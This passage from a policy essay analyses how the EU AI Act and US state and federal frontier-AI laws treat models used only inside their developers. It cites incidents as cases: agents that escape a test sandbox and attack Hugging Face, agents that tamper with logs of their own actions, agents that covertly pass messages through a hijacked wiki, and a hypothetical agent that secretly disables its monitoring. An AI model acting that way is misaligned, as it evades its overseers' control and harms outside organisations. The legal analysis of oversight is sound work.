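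For the engineer's checkpoint, this works better than looking for a deployment date. But someone has to notice that the assumption has failed, and habits often change without anyone writing it down. Charnock and colleagues concede that significant changes could be frequent, which might tempt companies to rush their reports. The 90-day limit covers changes that people miss, but the engineer's team went from a first trial to fixes that nobody read in about that time.

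### Presuming that a model is in use

Another way to handle gradual change is to reverse the burden of proof. The law could presume that any frontier model running inside a company is in use unless the company shows that it is being tested. Similarly, under American chemical law, a company that claims the research exemption must prove that it qualifies if the EPA asks.

To rebut the presumption, a company might have to produce a written plan, an end date, evidence that the model cannot reach outside systems, and a record of what happened to its output. The company could easily do this for the engineer's first trial, because she tried the model on ten old bugs and threw away the answers. Once her team started using the fixes, the company could no longer show that this was only a test. Nobody would need to identify the day the team began relying on the model. Any uncertainty would count against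 the company, because it has the records and can most easily keep them.

Several of the seven cases also become simpler. The office assistant, the checkpoint that writes training code and the model that generates training data are in use, because the company keeps and uses what they produce. A safety evaluation or a research prototype could qualify as a test, and so could access for outside testers if they have a defined task and an end date. A contractor's everyday work with the model could not qualify as a test. The overnight agents would count as in use unless the company could show otherwise for each kind of task in the queue.

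A presumption does not fully solve the problem, because it still needs a definition of a test. That definition has to require containment as well as a genuine test purpose, because purpose alone would have exempted OpenAI's July tests. OpenAI could not have met the containment requirement, since its agents had already reached the internet in May.

The objection to a presumption is that it would burden ordinary experiments. Researchers may start many small runs in a day and often choose the next one after seeing the last result, so they could hardly write a plan for each. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn boundary could discourage useful experiments. Safety research would be at risk too, because people who study model organisms need models that misbehave and would have to keep explaining why. A small laboratory might give up the work if it couldn't hire compliance staff as a large company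 could.

Some of this burden is avoidable. A company could prove its case once for a whole sandbox, then run any experiment inside it without further paperwork as long as the containment held and nothing it produced went into use. Weak models could be exempt. But broad approvals bring back the original difficulty, because a sandbox can change gradually too. Someone adds a connection to download a software package, someone else copies out a useful piece of code, and after a few months the description that justified the approval is out of date.

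How much the objection matters depends on what a company must do once a model counts as "in use". If it only has to keep logs and monitor the model, wrongly including an experiment does little harm. If it has to wait weeks for approval, the same mistake could stop a line of research. A presumption is therefore much easier to defend for record-keeping and monitoring than for approval requirements.

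## Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act does not state whether it covers a frontier model that only its maker uses, and several relevant provisions seem to conflict. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of frontier models, so the answer could cost a company money. The Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over models that attacked outsiders during tests.

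The Act raises two separate questions about unreleased models: whether it covers a model that its maker never releases, and what a company must do before releasing a model that it does cover. A company might have no duties for a prototype it only ever uses in-house, yet have duties months before launch for a model it plans to sell.

### AI systems and general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model is a trained network that can competently do many different tasks. An AI system takes input and generates outputs such as content or decisions, and it usually combines a model with other software. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a model that can run inside it. Within a company, a coding agent with access to the company's code is a system, and the trained network it runs on is a model.

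Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants. A coding agent that repairs training runs is not on the high-risk list. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> mathematical operations, a level that frontier models passed several years ago. The maker of an in-house coding agent would therefore have few duties if the Act covered the agent only as a system, but many more if it also covered the underlying model.

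These are the main provisions on scope, from the text that the Council of the EU (2024) published:

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Covers companies, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market or put AI systems into service in the EU |
| Article 2(1)(b) | Covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems |
| Article 2(1)(c) | Covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their systems' output in the EU |
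| Article 3(11) | Defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union" |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts systems and models that a company specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, except tests in real-world conditions |
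| Article 3(63) | Leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market |
| Recital 97 | Treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service, but excuses some purely internal processes |

A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

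The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which loosens the duty to train staff and bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It also gives companies more time to meet the high-risk rules, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment did not settle whether the Act covers internal use, and lawyers were still debating the question in October.

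CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own model. If the Act covers an in-house agent, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model.

### Four arguments for coverage

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four arguments that the Act covers internal use.

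The most direct argument that the Act covers internal use relies on the words "own use". On this reading, a company puts a system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the EU, even if nobody pays and nobody outside the company can use it. The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the user is an employee or a customer. EU law also treats in-house diagnostic tests as put into service.

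The argument that the Act covers internal use depends on where the model is used, and Pistillo concedes that the meaning of "in the Union" is still unclear. An engineer in Paris who uses an agent running on American servers is probably using it in the Union. If only staff in California use the agent, the argument fails.

Another argument relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market", which the Act defines through supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The EU's regulation on deforestation counts a company's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity. If the same is true under the AI Act, a company could place a system on the market by giving it to its own engineers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models lend this some support by listing use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model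 on the market. But the guidelines have to be read with Recital 97, which exempts some internal processes, so the example probably does not cover every in-house use. Pistillo also doubts the broad reading, because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The Act also covers "deployers" in the EU. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, so in this law deploying a system means using it. An American company whose engineers in Dublin use a system would be a deployer there, even if it developed the system entirely in the United States. But deployers have few duties unless the system is high-risk, so this would add few obligations for a company using a coding agent.

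Under Pistillo's remaining argument, the Act can cover a company with no users in the EU if someone there uses its system's output. Recital 12 describes outputs as "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions", which is broad enough to include code and research results. A company could avoid this provision by keeping the outputs out of its European offices, unless regulators also counted outputs that it had built into a product sold in Europe.

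All four arguments depend on some link to the EU, so a company could avoid them by keeping the model, its users and its results in the United States. That would be awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have staff in Europe, but feasible for a small group working on one secret prototype.

### Whether covering the system covers the model

The arguments about own use, deployers and output all concern systems, but the duties that matter most for frontier AI apply to models. Article 2(1)(a) covers a company that places a model on the market, but not one that only puts a model into service. On a literal reading, a company could use a model in-house indefinitely without the model rules applying.

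Pistillo replies that weights do nothing useful by themselves. To use a model, a company has to connect it to an interface, tools and other software, which turns it into a system. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover the model behind an agent that staff use every day.

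He adds that the literal reading would have the perverse result of covering in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempting those built on the most capable general ones. He acknowledges a possible defence, that lawmakers may have meant the rules for general-purpose models to be a lighter version of the rules for systems.

Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption in Recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from the articles. His opponents could argue that the same principle limits Recital 97. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a model available "on the Union market", and an agent that only employees can use is not on any market in the ordinary sense.

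Recital 97 also makes an exception to the model rules when a company uses its own model only for in-house work that does not affect people's rights and is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to outsiders. A model that summarises staff meetings probably qualifies, but one that writes the training code for the company's next product may not, because the company might be unable to finish the product on time without it. "Essential" is a strict standard, though, and the company could argue that its engineers would eventually have written the code themselves.

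The exception may not matter for frontier models. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. This sentence is the best textual support for covering the most capable in-house models. Critics could answer that an obligation is only "relevant" if the articles impose it.

The Act is best read as covering a frontier model once staff in the EU use it as an agent in their everyday work. This reading depends heavily on one recital, and no court has ruled on the question.

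### Research on a model and research by a model

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, it still has two exemptions for research, one for research that people do on a model (Article 2(8)) and one for models used to do research (Article 2(6)).

Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting work on a model, such as training and testing, until the model is first used, inside the company or outside. Companies would have to identify that moment, which is difficult when staff come to rely on a checkpoint gradually. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers everything up to the last round of training or only early planning and experiments.

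The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. This definition describes a planned trial and fits poorly when agents break out of a sandbox, because the company did not choose to test them in the real world. The limit on the exemption may therefore not bring an escaped model back under the Act.

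Article 2(6) exempts a model only if the company developed it "specifically" for scientific research and that is its "sole" purpose. Recital 25 confirms that any other system used for research remains covered. A frontier model that both designs experiments and drafts sales contracts therefore fails the test, as does a model that the company also plans to sell.

The difference between scientific and product-oriented research matters only for a model that a company builds solely to do research, which could include an automated AI researcher kept for internal use. Under Pistillo's criteria from chemical law, such a model would be doing science if it studied how networks represent information, but not if it worked on making models more capable. The Act would therefore cover most of the automated AI research that worries people.

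A company could answer by citing the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which treats scientific research as a broad category that includes "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. By that standard, nearly everything an AI company's research department does would count as scientific research. But chemical law is the closer comparison because it separates scientific from product-oriented research, as Recital 25 of the AI Act does.

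The phrase "AI systems or AI models" in Article 2(6) creates another gap. A company might build a research-only system around a general-purpose model, and Pistillo leaves open whether the system could be exempt even if the model is not.

Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. This could mean models that researchers are still working on, or models that carry out research. On the second reading, a company could use a model for automated AI research for years without it counting as a general-purpose model under the Act. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which limits the scientific exemption to models with a single purpose. The limit would have little point if any unreleased model that did research already fell outside the definition. Recital 97 also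 narrows the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a checkpoint that staff also use for office work would not qualify.

### Duties before release

Under Recital 97, the obligations for a model apply once a company places it on the market. The months before release still matter, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development and use, as well as from its sale. They must also test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

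The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed all of it. Signatories commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market. They may continue to develop or use the model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself, so this condition also applies to internal use of a covered model.

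The Code requires companies to examine a model's ability to automate AI research as one source of risk. Before release, companies also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. As Pistillo notes, this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, supervise or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company expects to develop the model further over the next six months, including with help from other AI.

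If a company plans to put a model on the market, these duties also affect the period of internal use, because a company that skipped its risk assessments then would have trouble writing an honest Model Report later. But the AI Office may receive the report only after staff have used the model for weeks. If the company never releases the model, the report may have no due date.

The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large initial training run, and they count anything the company later builds from that run as the same model. The company's duties for a released model would therefore also cover in-house variants of it, but not a prototype that the company trained from scratch and kept to itself.

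### The Hugging Face incident under the Act

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Act applies to them differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so even the version with reduced safeguards was a copy of a released model. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI would struggle to rely on it for a later test of Sol. OpenAI's duties to reduce risks and report serious incidents probably applied.

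The prototype that caused most of the damage is a harder case. The scientific exemption is unlikely to apply, because training a model for persistence and teamwork looks like product research. The prototype also ran as an agent, so it was part of a system. But only a few staff had used it, all for research, and OpenAI could argue that it was still testing the model and had never put it into service. The answer might also depend on where those staff worked. If OpenAI had built the prototype from the same initial training run as a released model, these points would matter much less under the Commission's guidelines.

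In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues from the prototype's role that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that build their own successors, since much of that work is internal use.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. If the prototype had carried out the same attack without Sol, no released model would have been involved, and the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

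According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission does not police testing itself, but it considers that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The lawyer Barry Scannell took the opposite view. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), legal experts questioned the Act's reach because the incidents happened during testing.

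The Commission's position makes sense as policy because it leaves laboratories alone until someone outside is hurt, but it is harder to find in the Act's text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to the victim. The provision on output used in the EU doesn't clearly help either. If agents attack a server in France, the effects are in the EU, but it is odd to say the victim used the agents' output.

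A narrower legal theory avoids some of these problems. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the violation would be OpenAI's failure to control a foreseeable risk while developing and testing its models, and the escape would be evidence of that failure. This matches Article 55, which mentions risks from development. The theory still requires a model that the Act covers, so it fits Sol well, but it is unclear whether it applies to the prototype.

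### The German wiki

The first known incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers concerned a different episode, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts over two months in the spring of 2026. Outside researchers discovered the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 and called it a case of misalignment, although the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

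The Commission soon confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI had filed it. He told reporters that the EU had "seen many losses of control recently", according to *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story in The Star.

The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI confirmed the incident weeks after its leaders learned of it, so even the 15-day deadline could have expired.

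It is unclear whether either deadline applied. The agents took over someone else's website, which resembles a breach, but they stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The Next Web points out that no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but does no concrete damage. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the company was fulfilling or whether the agents ran on a released model. A company may file a report it is not required to file, so the filing does not prove that the Act covered the agents.

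Another limitation of the deadlines is that the Code counts days from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face attack, the count would start on July 20, when OpenAI says it linked its agents to the attack, rather than July 11, when the attack began. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and an incident that nobody notices has no deadline. Outsiders could find the wiki because it was on the public internet, but they could not have found the same messages on a private server inside OpenAI.

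### Enforcement since August 2026

On July 31, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later, on August 2. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing to take corrective measures or for supplying incomplete information.

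The power to evaluate a model before release does not settle whether the Act covers internal use. It is useful against a company that plans to sell in Europe, because the Commission can threaten to keep the product off the market, but that threat has no force for a prototype the company never intended to sell.

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. MLex described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also concerned the attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office sent these after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive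 vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests in Dublin in October. She said they covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

Information requests suit this problem because the Commission needs facts that only the companies have. It wanted to know, for instance, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Whether the Act applies could depend on where the staff worked, which training run produced the prototype and whether anyone relied on it outside the tests. A company that doubts that the Act covers an unreleased model might refuse to answer questions about it, but would risk a fine if the Commission was right that the Act applied.

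*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed another similar case on September 18. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. If the Commission decides that the Act does not cover attacks during testing, it will have no power under the Act over a kind of incident that several of the largest developers have now reported.

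On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, it had not opened proceedings as of December 6. It has made no finding against either company. If the Commission proceeds against OpenAI, it could base the case on Sol and leave the prototype's status undecided. To fine OpenAI over the prototype, it would have to establish that the Act covers a model the company never released.

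## What US state and federal law requires before release

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so the main duties come from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's phases in over 2027 and 2028. All three states define deployment as making a model available to outsiders, but each also imposes some duties on companies for models they never release.

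### Who California's law covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety law.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold partway through training, when staff may already be using an earlier checkpoint.

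A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

The Act's definition of deployment excludes third-party access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can bring in outside testers without this counting as deployment.

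The Act is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Because the definition includes development and use, a company cannot ignore a risk just because nobody outside the company can run the model.

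### California's duties before release

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. Several of the required topics concern models inside the company. The framework must describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
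- protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft, including by its own staff
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but if it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework is therefore enforceable, but the penalty is small. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

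A large developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. This duty applies even if staff rarely use the model and the company does not plan to release it. But the company must summarise only the assessments it has made, and the Act does not set how often it must make them. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

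SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. These protections cover reports about models that are never released to customers. Employees who aren't responsible for such risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

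A company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. If a company never releases a model, it never has to publish this report, so the public may not learn how dangerous the company judged the model to be.

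### What "extensively" leaves open

SB 53 does not define "extensively". The word could refer to how many staff use a model, how many hours its agents run, how much research depends on it, or what permissions it has. A model can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, two thousand employees might use one model to summarise meetings, while six researchers give another full access to the training cluster.

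Counting users would have been a poor test of extensive use for the main model in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI could reasonably have argued that use by a few staff was not extensive. Anthropic's wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview before release sounds extensive by any ordinary standard, but the Act provides no way to determine when that use became extensive enough to count under it.

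In practice, each company decides what counts as "extensive" use. If its framework requires a review before anyone outside the training team uses a model, the attorney general can enforce that requirement. If the framework only repeats the statutory phrase, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company's use was extensive. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by defining the term precisely.

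There is a reasonable case for a flexible word like "extensive", since any fixed number of users or hours would be arbitrary. American chemical law also avoids a fixed figure, but it puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas an AI company in California does not have to prove that its use of a model is not extensive.

The vagueness of "extensively" affects only the review before use. The quarterly summaries and the duty to manage risks from internal use apply to any amount of internal use. California's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it isn't required to advise on the meaning of "extensively".

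### Which incidents a company must report

Every frontier developer in California, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must indicate whether the incident was associated with internal use. These events count:

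- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from someone altering or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

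This list may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while SB 53 was in force. No one reported any injuries, and the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face requested is a tenth of the Act's threshold for property damage. The deception provision fits best, because the agents tried to tamper with logs of their own actions during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deceit. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company's monitoring.

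Small developers have the same duty to report, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

### New York's registration rule

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definitions of frontier model, large developer and deployment match California's, and the framework it requires must cover the same topics.

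The main addition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is registration. The act forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pays a share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

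Since the ban covers developing a model, the company has to register before it has anything to release. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office would learn from it who is building frontier models, but not what the models can do or whether staff are already using them.

New York also gives companies much less time than California to report a critical safety incident. A company has 72 hours from when it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. If the incident had qualified under both laws, New York's deadline would have been July 23 and California's August 4.

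The wording on internal use is slightly stricter too. A company needs the office's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries. The company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which makes it riskier to repeat the word "extensively" without explaining it. The office can issue rules to carry out the Act and could use them to define "extensively".

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if at least some of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. A model trained in Texas would probably be covered if researchers in Manhattan helped design it. It is less clear whether the model "operates" in New York when one employee there sends questions to a server elsewhere. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the territorial limit may help the Act withstand legal challenges. SB 53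 has no such territorial limit. MultiState also notes that the final Act dropped earlier proposals for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois restored both in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It was the third state to pass a law of this kind and the first to require annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

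The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a disclosure statement much like New York's before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement starts on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the framework requirements, including those on internal use. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. The company must give the auditor unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

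An auditor could discover, for example, that staff began using a model before the company did a review it had promised in its framework. But the auditor would measure the company against its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit while running a dangerous model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration on January 1, 2027; framework and audit on January 1, 2028 |
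| Registration before developing a model | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
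| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation of the main duties | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three states requires a company to get a model approved before staff use it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The federal bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part. A company would count as a developer once it took steps to start a training run. It would have to give the department its code, training data and weights on request.

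The bill would also bar companies from deploying a model unless they meet these duties. But it defines deployment as making a model available outside the company's custody. A company that refused to take part could not sell its model, but it could still use the model in-house to write training code for the next one.

That company would still break the law by refusing to take part. Violating either the duty to participate or the ban carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, so the bill could put financial pressure on internal use even though the ban would not cover it. A company might argue that it is not a developer under the bill because a model it never sells is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument would be hard to maintain if staff in several states relied on the model.

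The bill requires companies to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so a company that took part could deploy its model whatever the results. PolicySoup's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists the bill as still in committee.

### Early access under the June executive order

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Conner, it called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

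The 30 days count back from release, so they can start after staff have begun using a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which outside partners received on April 7, a 30-day arrangement would have given the government access on March 8 at the earliest, 12 days after Anthropic's staff first had it. A model that a company never intends to release has no date to count back from. The government's stronger tool over internal use that month was export control, which briefly kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using two models.

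### The FRONTIER Act and the attempt to override state law

The executive order came in the same week as a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, as IAPP's *A View from DC* notes. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft on June 4. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could override all three state frontier laws.

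A bar on regulating development would especially weaken oversight of internal use. New York's registration rule expressly applies to developing a model, so it would be easy to challenge. A state could more plausibly defend the transparency report as a rule about release, but that report provides no oversight of a model kept in-house.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' definition of deployment but goes further than any of them on internal use:

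- A large developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. The word "extensively" is gone.
- Loss of control of a model would be reportable within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, which would make the Hugging Face break-in a much clearer case.
- The largest developers would need a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and to report at least every six months.
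- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order that forbids a company to use a model for one purpose, or until it adds a particular safeguard, while letting other work continue. By default, the order would also cover models the company made by further training the same weights. Unlike the Illinois audit, the outside assessment could find a company's framework inadequate even if the company had followed it exactly.

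According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would also override state laws that impose new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would leave states free to protect consumers and minors. Its sponsors defend a single standard, and in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws.

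The three existing laws are similar enough that companies can still manage the differences, but the deadlines already vary, and more states could add more variations. For internal use, replacing state rules with the bill's federal duties would be favourable if Congress passed the whole bill. The danger is a compromise that kept the override of state law but weakened the federal duties. The bill's framework, registration and audit duties would start no earlier than a year after enactment, so if the override took effect at once, companies could have fewer duties during that year than they have now.

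LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on July 23 and pending in House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

### One company's filings

Suppose a company called Fennimore has its headquarters in San Francisco and research staff in New York and Chicago. It earns $800 million a year from ordinary software. On October 1, 2027, it starts training its first model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Staff use the finished model for AI research from January to August 2028, and Fennimore never sells it or shows it to anyone outside. Assuming the state laws do not change and Congress passes nothing, Fennimore's filings would be:

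| When | What Fennimore files or publishes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement and payment | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
| From October 1, 2027 | Frontier AI framework | Its own website, under California and New York law; Illinois law also applies from January 1, 2028 |
| Every three months | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services; the same New York and Illinois agencies |
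| During 2028 | Illinois audit, with a summary and redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | Its own website; the Illinois agency and attorney general also receive the redacted report |
| By October 2028 | Renewed disclosure statement | The Illinois agency |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident | Incident report | New York's Department of Financial Services; the Illinois agency and attorney general |
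| Within 15 days of discovering the same incident | Incident report | California Office of Emergency Services |

Suppose that on May 8, 2028, Fennimore discovers that one of its agents has secretly disabled the software monitoring it, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Fennimore must tell New York and Illinois by May 11 and California by May 23. Employees in California and Illinois who are responsible for such risks could also report the incident to state officials themselves.

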